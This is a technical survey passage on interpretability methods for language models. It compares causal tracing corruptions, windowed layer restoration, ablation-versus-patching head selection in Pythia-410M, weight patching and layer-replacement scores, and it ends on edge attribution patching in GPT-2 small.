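This account fits the table. A swap leaves the correct answer very unlikely (at a logit difference of −6.85, it is about a thousandth as likely as the other answer), and the choice of score changes the ratio by a factor of 3.5. Noise usually leaves the correct answer more likely than a swap does, and the choice of score changes the ratio by a factor of 2.3.

The ratios are limited evidence about the hypothesis because they sum over all the layers, including the first few. They show how much each token position matters, but not whether the middle layers are responsible.

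### Why noise may push the model outside its normal range

During training, a model's layers only receive activations that come from real tokens. Adding noise with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors creates inputs unlike any of these. If the noise is independent of the token, the noised vector typically lies about √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2 times as far from the average token vector as a real one does. Later layers may respond to it in ways unrelated to the missing fact, as the Name Mover heads seemed to do in GPT-2 small.

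Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage caused by replacing an activation. The replacement deletes information, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The model may then treat the input as a different one, or combine signals that never occurred together in training.

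To reduce spoofing, they repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with the subject's token vectors replaced by a learned constant instead of noise. They trained the constant so that the restored run would recover as much of the answer's probability as possible. The difference was clearest for attention at the end of the prompt, where restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, compared with a highest peak of 20.2% with noise. In the windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. This training favours high peaks, but it can't explain the near-zero values in those windows. Noise made the attention peak less distinct than the constant did, whereas for the MLP blocks it gave a sharper peak than swapping did.

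Unnatural activations can visibly affect the output. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), noise led to repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags in 6 of 10 test cases. The main findings about the model's structure still held when the experiments used neutral words instead of noise, so the use of noise is a reason to repeat an experiment rather than discard its result.

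Swapping subjects gives the model a natural prompt, but the patched run may still be unnatural because it combines activations from two prompts. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that many kinds of intervention often produce activations outside a model's normal range.

The distance between the clean and corrupted runs also affects what a patch can show about the intact model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compared restoring each attention head in a corrupted run with breaking it in a clean run. The two effects differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. They proved an upper limit on this term that grows with the distance between clean and corrupted activations. In GPT-2 small,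 the rankings of heads by these two effects had a correlation of 0.919 when the corruption swapped the names already in the sentence, but 0.509 when it replaced them with unrelated names. They didn't test noise, but noise strong enough for causal tracing probably moves activations a long way too.

### Restoring several layers together

In sliding-window patching, researchers restore a block of adjacent layers, record one effect, move the block up by one layer and repeat. They plot each effect at the middle of its block. In the original map, the MLP peak at layer 17 came from restoring layers 13 to 22 together, so it doesn't show that layer 17 has a large effect by itself.

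Zhang and Nanda checked this by restoring each MLP layer separately and adding up the effects within each window. With noise and probability, as in the original study, the joint effect at the peak exceeded the sum by these factors:

- 1.40 for windows of three layers
- 1.75 for windows of five layers
- 1.59 for windows of ten layers

With other scores and corruptions, the excess was typically at least 20%. The middle layers showed a weak peak or none when they were restored one at a time.

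They suggest two reasons. When a researcher restores only layer 15, layer 16 still computes its output from a partly corrupted stream and adds that output back in. Restoring both layers prevents this. The layers may also work together on a computation that none can complete alone, such as greatly increasing the logit of the correct answer.

Using probability as the score can add to the excess. In the two-answer example, suppose three layers each raise the correct logit by 1. Restoring any one of them alone adds 0.029 to the probability, so the three separate effects total 0.088. Restoring all three together adds 0.251, or 2.8 times as much, even though their effects on the logit are additive. Logit difference avoids this particular distortion.

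Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the general formula for removing components, and the same algebra applies to restoring them. If Y is the score, the joint effect of restoring layers 1 and 2 is

E(1,2) = E(1) + E(2) + [Y(1,2) − Y(1) − Y(2) + Y(none)],

where the bracket is the interaction between the two layers. A window of five layers has 26 such terms, one for each combination of two or more layers, and a window of ten has 1,013. Single-layer effects reveal none of them. The terms can also be negative. In GPT-2 small, replacing the output of all 144 attention heads with output from a prompt with unrelated names lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than doing so for only the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit (4.75).

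Restoring a window of layers together can also move a peak. Hase and colleagues note that the window is cut short at the edge of a model. With a window of ten, the value for layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, while the value for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 therefore has an advantage over the layers below it because more layers are restored. In GPT-J, the peaks for individual facts shifted towards the first and last layers as the window became smaller. Zhang and Nanda recommend restoring single layers first and using windows only if the effects are too small to see.

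### What remains of the hypothesis

The role of MLP blocks at the subject has the broadest support, since both the map of effects and the freezing experiment point to them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds evidence from a very different kind of model, one that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing facts with noise again pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, though with a weaker peak. A gradient method found the same site, and disabling MLP layers confirmed it.

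MLP blocks may share this role with attention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking early MLP layers severely impairs recall in GPT and Llama models, but that in Qwen models, blocking early attention layers also does substantial damage. In a test closer to causal tracing, attention in Qwen had looked almost irrelevant.

The hypothesis also depends on whether the model is recalling a fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 prompts from Meng and colleagues' dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. They judged that 510 probably allow a shortcut, such as inferring a country from a person's name, and that 365 concern subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. They then built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, shortcuts and guesses, and repeated the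 tracing with noise as the corruption and probability as the score. Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Guesses relied on late layers at the end of the prompt, and shortcuts had no decisive site.

When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three kinds of prompts in roughly equal parts, the original pattern reappeared, even though two thirds of the prompts didn't show it on their own. This strengthens the hypothesis for facts the model actually recalls, but an average over correct answers can hide other mechanisms. Saynova and colleagues did not repeat the test with swapped subjects.

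The importance of the last subject token is less certain. It matters more than the middle tokens in three of the four combinations in the table, and its importance varies between facts. For example, Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL relies mainly on "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", to recall where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters.

The concentration in the middle layers depends most on the set-up. In GPT-2 XL, it is clear only when researchers use noise and restore several layers together, and even then the best depth differs from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues chose the best window and token separately for each prompt, restoring the MLP outputs raised the average probability to 23.6%, close to the original 27.0%. The best single choice for all prompts raised it to only 15.0%.

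## Evidence-counting heads in Pythia-410M: removing an effect against reproducing it

Causal tracing ranks components by how well they restore a behaviour. Ranking them by how much of the behaviour disappears when they are ablated can select different components. Li and colleagues combined the two tests in a single score for attention heads in Pythia-410M and compared the heads it selected with those from simpler rankings.

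### Why the two tests choose different heads

Suppose four heads produce a logit difference of 4. Heads A and B add 2 only if both are on. Heads C and D add the other 2 if at least one is on. All four heads are off in the corrupted run, and ablating a head also turns it off.

| Heads chosen | Loss when ablated in the clean run | Gain when restored in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 2 | 0 |
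| C alone, or D alone | 0 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 4 |
| A, C and D | 4 | 2 |
| All four | 4 | 4 |

The top two heads are A and B when heads are scored individually by removal, and C and D when they are scored by restoration. The choice still depends on the measure when whole sets are scored. The best three heads for restoring the behaviour are A, B and one of C and D, while the best three for removing it are C, D and one of A and B.

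Adding the two scores helps in this example. Each head then raises the total by 2, whichever heads the researcher has already chosen, so a search that adds one head at a time finds all four. A search that scores only removal gets stuck after choosing A, because no second head increases the loss.

The tests also differ when one component feeds another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's output alone brings back the answer, but restoring the head's output does nothing because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting either component in the clean run breaks the behaviour. Restoration can therefore succeed with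 only a cross-section of the circuit (a set of components that all the relevant information passes through) and leave out everything before it.

### Backup heads

Heads C and D are an extreme case of backup, since each replaces the other completely. Backup in real models is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier finding that it makes up for about 70% of the lost effect. Ablating a head that adds 1 to the logit difference would then lower that difference by only 0.3, so the head would rank below one that adds 0.4 and has no backup. Backup also explains why ablating all three Name Movers in GPT-2 small did so little damage.

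One remedy is to prevent later heads from reacting. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *HydraHead* to find which heads in Qwen3-1.7B need full attention and which could use an approximation that takes less compute. Full attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so it takes a lot of compute in long texts. For each head, they placed its output from a corrupted prompt into the clean run, held the outputs of all later attention layers at their clean values, and measured the drop in logit difference.

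When the later layers are frozen, a head that works only through later heads seems useless. Tan and colleagues therefore used path patching to find the heads that feed the ones they had already identified. Ranking by removal suits their purpose because they replace the lowest-ranked heads. But a score measured with later layers frozen may overstate what the finished model loses, since its backup heads can compensate. After further training, a model with one full-attention head for every seven that use less compute matched the long-context performance of a model that mixed whole layers at a ratio of one to three.

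### A behaviour without a correct answer

Li and colleagues studied how Pythia-410M's preference between two words changes with the number of times a letter occurs. Each prompt contains 200 letters that are either B or C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request to choose "various" or "successful". Neither word is correct. The readout is the logit difference

y = z(various) − z(successful),

and the count effect Δ is the average of y with 150 Bs minus its average with 50 Bs. Since both prompts are equally valid, neither is the corrupted one.

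The letters come in four orderings, each with its own count effect:

- FRONT has all the Bs first (Δ = 0.239).
- BACK has all the Cs first (Δ = 1.965).
- INTERLEAVE alternates the two letters for as long as both last (Δ = 1.659).
- RANDOM shuffles them (Δ = 3.184 on average).

Changing the counts also changes which positions hold a B, so the count effect may partly be an effect of position. Order alone clearly matters, since moving 150 Bs from the front of the prompt to the back raises y by 1.468.

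All the main interventions take place at the last token of the prompt. To test removal, Li and colleagues set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and measured the remaining count effect:

shrink = 1 − |Δ after ablation| / |Δ|.

To test reproduction, they replaced the heads' outputs with their average outputs on prompts with the other count. If G is the resulting change in y, counted as positive when it goes towards the other count's value, then

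match = 1 − |Δ − G| / |Δ|.

They patched in both directions, from 150 Bs to 50 and from 50 to 150, and averaged the two values. Shrink and match both equal 1 for a perfect result and 0 when the intervention changes nothing. Match also penalises overshooting. A patch that moves y by Δ scores 1, one that moves it by 2Δ scores 0, and one that moves it by 3Δ scores −1, the same as a patch that moves it by Δ in the wrong direction.

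Averaging the two directions gives a partial score to heads that a single direction would miss. If heads A and B from the example produced the count effect, patching A alone would have no effect in one direction and the full effect in the other, so its average match would be 0.5. The same holds for C and D, with the directions reversed. Match is therefore less likely than an ablation score to miss two heads that can substitute for each other.

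The selection score is a weighted sum,

Q = λ × shrink + (1 − λ) × match,

with λ = 1/2 in the main experiments. Li and colleagues include both terms because each test can mislead. Ablation may abolish the count effect merely by disrupting the model, and a patch may shift the answer even though other heads would preserve the effect after an ablation.

The search begins with sensitivity, a measure that takes little compute and no intervention. A head's direct contribution to y is the part of its output that points from "successful" towards "various", and its sensitivity is how much this contribution changes between the two counts. Li and colleagues take the 192 most sensitive of the 384 heads, compute Q for each one separately, and keep the best 48. Greedy search then builds a set of up to 12 heads, guided by the Q of the whole set.

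### Three selections of the same size

The number of heads needed varies with the ordering. In FRONT, head 10.2 alone gives a shrink of 0.906 and a match of 0.974. In BACK, the search uses all 12 heads, and ablating them still leaves a count effect of 0.678 out of 1.965, a shrink of 0.655.

Li and colleagues compared these sets with two others of the same size, one made up of the most sensitive heads and the other of the heads with the highest match when patched one at a time from 150 Bs to 50. They then tested each set as a whole.

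| Ordering (heads) | Joint search: shrink, match | Joint search: sum | Sensitivity: shrink, match | Sensitivity: sum | Single-head patching: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT (1) | 0.906, 0.974 | 1.880 | 0.920, 0.960 | 1.880 | 1.865 |
| BACK (12) | 0.655, 0.759 | 1.414 | 0.704, 0.648 | 1.352 | 1.285 |
| INTERLEAVE (3) | 0.916, 0.914 | 1.830 | 0.934, 0.831 | 1.765 | 1.695 |
| RANDOM (about 7) | 0.866, 0.823 | 1.689 | 0.895, 0.716 | 1.611 | 1.520 |

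The joint search has the highest sum in three orderings and ties for it in the fourth, but its gain comes entirely from reproducing the count effect. The most sensitive heads remove more of the effect in every ordering, so a researcher who wants to suppress it would do slightly better to choose heads by sensitivity, at least when the set size is fixed.

This is probably because sensitivity predicts removal better than reproduction. When Li and colleagues sampled 500 sets of heads in each ordering, the summed direct contributions correlated at 0.841 to 0.923 with the reduction from ablation, but at 0.755 to 0.884 with the gains from patching.

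They also set thresholds of 0.85 for shrink and 0.70 for match. The joint search and the sensitivity ranking both pass in FRONT, INTERLEAVE and RANDOM, and both fail in BACK. A set that passes must have shrink and match scores that sum to at least 1.55. Single-head patching falls below that sum in BACK and in RANDOM (1.520), so it fails in both.

More heads might eventually be enough in BACK. Going from 8 heads to 12 raised shrink from 0.598 to 0.655, and at that rate reaching 0.85 would take about 14 more heads. This estimate is optimistic because each new head has tended to add less than the one before.

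The evidence for the joint search is also weaker than it appears in the table. FRONT, BACK and INTERLEAVE allow only one prompt for each count, so the final test in these orderings used the same two prompts as the selection. This favours the joint search, which maximises the score used in the test. The prompts do vary in RANDOM, where the joint search beat sensitivity by 0.039 in Q (95% interval 0.015 to 0.065) in a separate run at higher numerical precision with eight heads per set.

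The effect of the goal is clearer when the search procedure stays the same and only λ changes. The values below are averages over the four orderings.

| Goal of the search | Heads | Shrink | Match | Jaccard index with the balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction only (λ = 0) | 6.25 | 0.725 | 0.895 | 0.650 |
| Balanced (λ = 1/2) | 5.75 | 0.836 | 0.868 | 1 |
| Removal only (λ = 1) | 5.00 | 0.890 | 0.645 | 0.580 |

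Searching only for heads that remove the effect finds heads that are considerably worse at reproducing it, and searching only for reproduction weakens removal to a lesser degree. The balanced search scores only 0.054 lower on shrink and 0.027 lower on match than the specialised searches, so a researcher who doesn't yet know what the heads are for loses little by using both tests. The sets of heads differ more than these averages suggest, so a claim that certain heads "carry" the count effect should name the test that selected them.

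### Choosing heads singly or together

The comparison with simpler rankings doesn't show that greedy search itself helps, because those rankings also use different scores. Li and colleagues note that they didn't test the natural control, which is to rank single heads by Q and take the top ones. In pools of eight heads, they found that adding a head to a set lowered Q in 17% to 31% of cases, so a larger set is not always better. Greedy search still came within 0.043 of the best possible set in these pools, but how close it comes with 48 candidates is unknown.

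In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the score fixed and varied how they chose heads. They studied gender bias with prompts such as "The technician told the customer that she". The continuation "could pay with cash" makes "she" the customer, which fits the stereotype, and "had completed the repair" makes her the technician. They replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with those from the same prompt ending in "he". Their score is the relative change in the ratio of the second continuation's probability to the first's.

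For pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the joint effect often differed from the sum of the two separate effects. Yan and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing a set:

- Rank the heads by their separate effects and take the top k.
- Use greedy search.
- Give each head a dial between 0 (no replacement) and 1 (full replacement), adjust all the dials together by gradient descent, and add penalties that push them towards 0 or 1 and limit how many stay on.

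When each method chose a fifth of GPT-2 small's heads, the scores on one set of bias prompts were 0.111 for the separate ranking, 0.116 for greedy search and 0.115 for the dials. In GPT-2 medium, on another set of prompts, they were 0.201, 0.224 and 0.218. The chosen heads differed more than the scores did. The set found with the dials had a Jaccard index of 0.64 with the greedy set but only 0.44 with the top of the separate ranking. Because different sets of heads can score nearly the same, the score is weak evidence of which heads are responsible.

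The separate ranking can also fail badly. With a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 0.279 on one dataset, less than the best of 1,000 random sets (0.322) and far less than the dials (0.752). On the other dataset, it scored higher than the dials, 0.450 to 0.366. A joint method like the dials can do worse than a separate ranking because gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best set.

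Greedy search also took almost six hours on GPT-2 medium, while the separate ranking took under three minutes and the dials took under two.

A stronger search is also better at exploiting flaws in the score. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues chose neurons that make GPT-2 medium continue "The nurse said that" with "he" instead of "she" when they take their activations from "The man said that". With up to 5% of the neurons, the separate ranking raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" about 100-fold on average, while the dials raised it about 68 million-fold. This ratio grows without limit as the probability of "she" approaches zero. The selected neurons therefore probably push the model well past the behaviour they were meant to reproduce, which Match would have penalised.

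### New counts, orderings and answer words

Li and colleagues next kept the selected heads fixed and changed the task. Shrink and match fell least when the task used new counts. Averaged over the pairs 0 and 150, 25 and 175, and 75 and 125, shrink was 0.832 in FRONT, 0.839 in INTERLEAVE, 0.786 in RANDOM and 0.612 in BACK, and match ranged from 0.689 to 0.874. These values are only a little lower than on the original counts, but none of the four sets still reaches the 0.85 threshold for shrink.

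Changing the ordering had much larger effects. In the higher-precision run, where every set had eight heads, match on a new ordering ranged from −0.84 to +0.89. A set chosen on one ordering can therefore work nearly as well on another, or do worse than no patch.

The small size of the count effect may explain some of the negative values, because the match divides the average error by the effect, Δ, and even a moderate error is large relative to a small Δ. In the original run, the RANDOM heads had a match of −0.912 when tested on FRONT, where Δ is only 0.239, so the average error was 1.912 × 0.239 = 0.457. The same error in BACK would have given a match of 0.77.

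In the original run, the 12 BACK heads also transferred well to FRONT. Their match there was 0.958, almost as high as the 0.974 of head 10.2, which is not among them. All 12 are in later layers than head 10.2 and may form a cross-section through which its signal passes, like the neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. If so, both head 10.2 and the 12 BACK heads can reproduce the effect, and neither is its only location. Head 10.2 transferred poorly to BACK, with a match of only 0.129, but comparing one head with 12 is hardly fair.

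The choice of answer words also matters. The table compares the heads chosen for "various" and "successful" with heads chosen separately for each pair of words.

| Answer words | Original heads: shrink, match | New heads: shrink, match | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 0.772, 0.810 | 0.812, 0.846 | 0.61 |
| A / B | 0.704, 0.741 | 0.861, 0.884 | 0.39 |
| cat / dog | 0.382, 0.431 | 0.642, 0.701 | 0.24 |

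With 256 random pairs of words in each ordering, the original heads passed both thresholds in only 6% of cases. If these heads only counted letters and other heads turned the count into an answer, the choice of words should matter much less. Many of the selected heads probably help write particular answers. The result also depends on the replacement used in the test, and other ways of ablating the heads lowered the shrink in BACK to as little as 0.52.

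### From letters to written reports

In the last test, Li and colleagues checked whether heads found with meaningless letters matter for a task with correct answers. They gave the model 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether more of them indicated one state than the other. Each state word occurred eight times, so the model couldn't find the answer by counting words. They asked every question in both directions, so "yes" was correct once and "no" once. Pythia-410M answered 77.2% correctly when 12 of the 16 reports supported one state, where guessing would give 50%.

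They ablated eight heads at a time and measured the loss of accuracy:

- Heads selected on letter prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answer words: 8.2 percentage points
- Heads selected on written reports about other states, in other wording: 15.2 points
- Random heads from the same layers as the selected ones: 0.8 points

The heads from the letter prompts thus account for about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, although they were chosen without using any reports. Their shrink on the new task was 0.428 and their match 0.463, compared with 0.734 and 0.766 for the heads chosen on reports. The two sets shared between three and four of their eight heads on average (mean Jaccard index 0.296).

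In an experiment with more states and wordings, ablating the heads found with the letter prompts lowered the score by 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2. The GPT-2 result is harder to interpret because the model answered both directions of a question correctly only 45.8% of the time. A model that answered according to the direction of the question, without using the reports, could reach 50%.

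The shared heads may weigh the evidence in both tasks, or they may only help to write the answer, since both tasks end in "yes" or "no". The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the transfer from "various" and "successful" to "cat" and "dog" is poor. Repeating the report task with the same eight heads but a different pair of answer words would help to distinguish these possibilities.

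## Two cases in which different scores largely agree

Li and colleagues chose different heads in Pythia-410M depending on whether they searched for heads that remove an effect or heads that reproduce it. The choice of score mattered much less in two studies from 2026, in which researchers replaced one score with another and found mostly the same components, or different ones that worked about as well.

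### Copying weights from a tuned model

*Weight Patching* moves weights instead of activations to find the components whose own weights produce an ability, because activation patching also picks out components that only pass a signal on. The method uses a base model that has only learned to continue text and a tuned version trained further to follow instructions. Both receive the same prompt. The experimenters copy one component's weights from the tuned version into the base model and measure how much closer the base model gets to the tuned one.

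Measuring this from the text alone is difficult. An instruction such as "answer in capital letters" applies to the whole response, so the logits of a single token say little about whether the model is following it. The selection score therefore uses an internal target vector, which the experimenters build in two steps:

1. They run the tuned model on prompts with the instruction and on the same prompts without it. The average difference in the residual stream at a fixed token position gives one vector per layer.
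2. They steer the base model with each of these vectors and keep the one that best makes it follow the instruction. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, they usually take the vector from layer 20.

If s is the similarity between the residual stream at that layer and the target vector, the score of a component is

E = [s(patched base) − s(base)] / [s(tuned) − s(base)],

averaged over prompts. It is 0 if the copied weights change nothing and 1 if they close the whole gap.

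### The check against KL divergence

To test whether the results depend on this unusual score, the study repeated the ranking using the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the patched model and the tuned model. It did this only for Llama-3.1-8B on English Capital, a task in which the model has to answer entirely in capital letters. The two scores produced nearly identical maps and shared most of their top 20 heads and top 200 neurons. The study shows this overlap in a bar chart but doesn't give exact numbers. Chance can't explain a large overlap, because Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons. Two random sets of 20 heads would share 0.4 heads on average, and two random sets of 200 neurons would share 0.09 neurons.

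The main experiments cover six tasks and three Llama models, and different scores may agree unusually well on one of those tasks, English Capital. Another experiment measured the overlap between the neurons that weight patching ranks highest and those found by tracing back from the 20 heads that activation patching ranks highest. In all three models, this overlap was larger for English Capital than for any other task. In Llama-3.1-8B it averaged 42%, compared with 21% to 39% for the other five.

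The target-vector score also can't detect components after layer 20, where the target vector is taken, because their weights don't affect the residual stream at that layer. The study normally uses KL divergence for those components. It reports similar patterns with a target vector taken from the last layer, so any agreement on late neurons must come from that variant.

Other choices affected the ranking more than the score did. With the same target vector, activation patching mostly selected heads in the middle layers, while weight patching tended to select neurons in early layers, and the two selections overlapped little. The estimation method also changed the ranking. Exact weight patching of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B took more than five days, so the study usually used a gradient estimate that took about five seconds. Averaged over the six tasks, the estimate recovered 67.5% of exact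 patching's top 20 heads and 53% of its top 1,000 neurons. If both neuron rankings in the KL check used gradient estimates, shared estimation errors may account for some of their agreement.

### Building models of intermediate size

In *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026), Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues compared scores for choosing which layers of a small model to replace with layers from a larger one to reach a given size. The small model, the student, had learned to imitate the larger one, the teacher. Each student layer corresponds to a block of one or more teacher layers. Replacing student layers with their teacher blocks gives models of intermediate size without further training, a technique from *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation* (2025).

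Kangaslahti and colleagues used greedy search, scoring each possible replacement on 64 sample texts, until they had rebuilt the teacher. For a student with 19 layers, this means testing 190 models instead of more than 524,000. They ran the search with three scores:

- KL divergence compares the model's next-token distribution with the teacher's.
- Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token.
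- Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their length. The vectors here are the last-layer activations of the new model and the teacher.

They tested the resulting versions of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-6.9B on ten classification tasks and three tasks that require written answers. KL divergence and perplexity did much better than cosine similarity. The two scores performed similarly on classification, but KL divergence gave more consistent results on written answers.

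Although the score-based orders gave similar results, random orders did worse. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured each order by the normalised area under its curve of classification accuracy against model size. The KL order reached 0.533 in Qwen3-4B, 0.571 in Qwen3-8B and 0.379 in Pythia-6.9B, while random orders averaged 0.409, 0.447 and 0.209.

Other papers on compressing models also find that KL divergence and perplexity give similar results. *EvoPress* (2024) found them comparable for choosing how many weights to remove from each part of a model, and KL divergence slightly better for choosing how precisely to store the weights. In *GeLaCo* (2025), which compresses the layers of Llama-2 7B, a search guided by perplexity produced a model with a KL divergence of 0.643 from the original. A search guided by KL divergence reduced this to 0.618, while one guided by the similarity of internal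 activations gave a much larger 1.624.

### Similar performance from different layers

Two scores can lead to equally good models without selecting the same layers. Kangaslahti and colleagues checked this in two small students, DistilBERT and DistilGPT2. Each has only six layers, so the researchers could evaluate all 64 combinations of student and teacher layers, and therefore all 720 orders of replacement. The table compares the order with the lowest perplexity overall with the order with the lowest KL divergence overall. Layers are numbered from 0, and a smaller area under the perplexity curve is better.

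| Student | Best order by perplexity | Best order by KL divergence | Area, perplexity order | Area, KL order | Mean area, all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.909 |
| DistilGPT2 | 4, 5, 3, 2, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.713 | 0.824 | 1.072 |

The two scores agree completely in DistilBERT. In DistilGPT2, the first three layers replaced are 3, 4 and 5 under one score and 0, 1 and 2 under the other. Yet the KL order is still among the best 5% of all orders by perplexity, and its improvement over the average is about 69% of the best order's.

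Someone who only needs a good model of intermediate size could therefore use either score. But a researcher who concluded from KL divergence that the first three layers of DistilGPT2 matter most would reach the opposite conclusion from perplexity. Some of the disagreement may come from the test texts, because Kangaslahti and colleagues measured KL divergence on a mixed collection and perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

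Two scores can be highly correlated and still disagree in this way. When Kangaslahti and colleagues measured both on Wikipedia articles, the correlation across the 64 models was 0.981 for DistilBERT and 0.955 for DistilGPT2. The models have zero to six replaced layers, and both scores generally improve as more layers are replaced. But choosing which layers to replace depends on the smaller differences between models with the same number of replacements.

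For the larger models, Kangaslahti and colleagues compare how well the KL and perplexity orders perform, but not which layers the two orders share. Their result is therefore evidence that the orders perform similarly, while the check in *Weight Patching* is evidence that two scores select the same components.

### When to expect agreement

Two scores are likely to agree if they respond to the same change in the output. This may explain why internal similarity agreed with KL divergence in *Weight Patching* but did poorly in layer replacement. In *Weight Patching*, steering had already shown that moving along the target vector changes the model's answers. The cosine similarity used in layer replacement compares whole activation vectors, so it also counts directions that hardly affect the output.

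Suppose a model's last activation has two numbers, and the model answers "Paris" if the first is positive and "Rome" if it is negative. The teacher's activation is (1, 10), so it answers "Paris". An activation of (1, 3) gives the right answer and has a cosine similarity of 0.975 to the teacher's. An activation of (−1, 10) gives the wrong answer but has a higher similarity, 0.980.

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes a related problem with scoring a layer by how much it changes the direction of its input. A layer may make a small change that later layers depend on, or a large change in dimensions that don't affect the result. Across three models and ten tasks, this score gave a wrong estimate of a layer's importance in 93.8% of cases, as measured by the performance lost when the layer was removed.

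KL divergence and perplexity both depend only on the output, but they compare it with different things. KL divergence rewards a model for matching the teacher, while perplexity rewards it for predicting the text. Kangaslahti and colleagues connect the two with the identity

D(teacher‖model) = log PPL(model) − log PPL(teacher),

where PPL is perplexity measured on next tokens drawn from the teacher's own predictions. The last term is the same for every candidate, so on such tokens the two scores always give the same ranking. On real text they can differ, depending on how far the teacher's predictions are from the actual frequencies. If using real text instead changes the log-perplexity of every candidate by at most η, the scores must still agree on any two candidates whose KL divergences differ by more than 2η.

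For example, suppose "She poured a cup of" is followed by "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half. The table compares two candidate models, using one teacher that predicts these frequencies correctly and another that gives "tea" a probability of 90%.

| Candidate's probability of "tea" | Perplexity | KL divergence from accurate teacher | KL divergence from inaccurate teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
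| 90% | 3.33 | 0.511 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.04 | 0.020 | 0.226 |

Both scores rank the second candidate higher with the accurate teacher, but with the inaccurate teacher, KL divergence ranks the first higher because that candidate reproduces the teacher's mistake.

Kangaslahti and colleagues likewise expect the two scores to be similar when the teacher is strong, which fits their results with Qwen and Pythia. That reasoning can't explain the result of the check in *Weight Patching*, because that check didn't use perplexity.

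Scores also tend to select the same components when a few components matter much more than the rest, because small differences between the scores then rarely change which ones rank highest. The two small students fit this explanation. In DistilBERT, replacing layers from last to first gives an area of 0.397, while the reverse order gives 0.968, and both scores choose the better order. In DistilGPT2, the same two orders give 0.815 and 0.824, so a small difference between two scores is enough to change the choice.

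In *Weight Patching*, this explanation is more convincing for heads than for neurons. Ablating a few of the top heads from activation patching severely damaged the tuned model's performance. Early neurons seem to work as a group. Ablating a fairly small set of them caused a sudden collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Neurons just inside and just outside the top 200 may therefore have very similar effects, so exactly which neurons make the list probably matters less than the overlap suggests.

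Two scores that agree can still both be poor guides to a third goal. In Qwen3-8B, replacing layers from last to first gave a better perplexity area than the KL order (0.318 against 0.357) but a worse accuracy area (0.495 against 0.571). *GeLaCo* similarly got its best overall task performance by combining KL divergence with internal similarity, even though the resulting model had a KL divergence of 1.604 from the original, more than twice that of the models found with KL divergence or perplexity alone.

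Two scores can also agree when both lead the search to the same mistake. In Llama-3.2-3B, greedy search with KL divergence did far worse than replacing layers from first to last. Its results recovered once Kangaslahti and colleagues forced it to replace the first layer first. They suspect that the way the student was built is partly responsible, and note that the first two layers of this model produce very different outputs, with a cosine similarity of 0.07 compared with 0.81 to 0.96 in the other three models. They didn't repeat the search with perplexity, but if perplexity tracks KL divergence as closely here as elsewhere, it would probably have led to the same bad first choice.

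## Circuits in GPT-2 small under thousands of analysis settings

The studies in which two scores agreed varied little besides the score. To find a whole circuit, a researcher also has to choose how to corrupt the prompts, what to substitute for ablated activations, and how many connections to keep. Mahale varied seven such choices together for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and counted how often two analyses produced the same description of the model.

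### From gradients to a circuit

Because all components share the residual stream, each one has a connection to every later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, counting each attention head's query, key and value inputs as separate destinations. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies. Patching a connection works like path patching with a single component as the destination.

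Edge attribution patching applies the gradient shortcut of attribution patching to each connection. If a(u) is the output of component u and x(v) is the input of a later component v, the score of the connection between them is

S(u→v) = [a(u) on the corrupted prompt − a(u) on the clean prompt] · ∂m/∂x(v),

where m is the selection score, such as the logit difference, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Suppose u's output is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, a difference of (−2, 0). If the gradient at v is (0.5, 3), the estimate is −1, so passing the corrupted output to v should lower m by about 1. At another destination, where the gradient is (0.1, 4), the same difference gives only −0.2.

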